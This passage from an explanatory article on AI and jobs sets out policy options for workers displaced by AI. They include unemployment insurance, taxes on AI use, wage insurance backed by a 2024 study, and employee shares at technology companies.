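Some of the proposals are meant to change what employers do, and others would help the people who lose out. Brookings lists more generous unemployment insurance, changes to the tax code, taxes on companies' use of AI and public funds that would share the profits. A tax on AI use would discourage assistance as well as replacement, because a nurse's question to a chatbot uses computing power just as an automated hospital helpline does. No tax of this kind has been in place long enough to learn from. Acemoglu and colleagues' proposals for AI include legal protection for workers' expertise when companies use it to train AI, but governments haven't tested these proposals on a large scale.

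Help for displaced workers has a better record. The United States used to offer wage insurance to people aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade and took lower-paid ones. It paid them part of the difference for up to two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and below the age limit and found that those who could claim went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The policy might help someone who loses an office job to AI, provided there are other jobs to take, but it would not help a graduate who never got a first job.

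Bot Mutiny reports that Wilmers and colleagues, in their study of Anthropic's workforce, suggest that technology companies give employees shares. Shares would give staff a reason to reveal the time they save, and a part of the gain if they train a system to do their work. But contractors whose work the company cancels and people it decides not to hire would get none.
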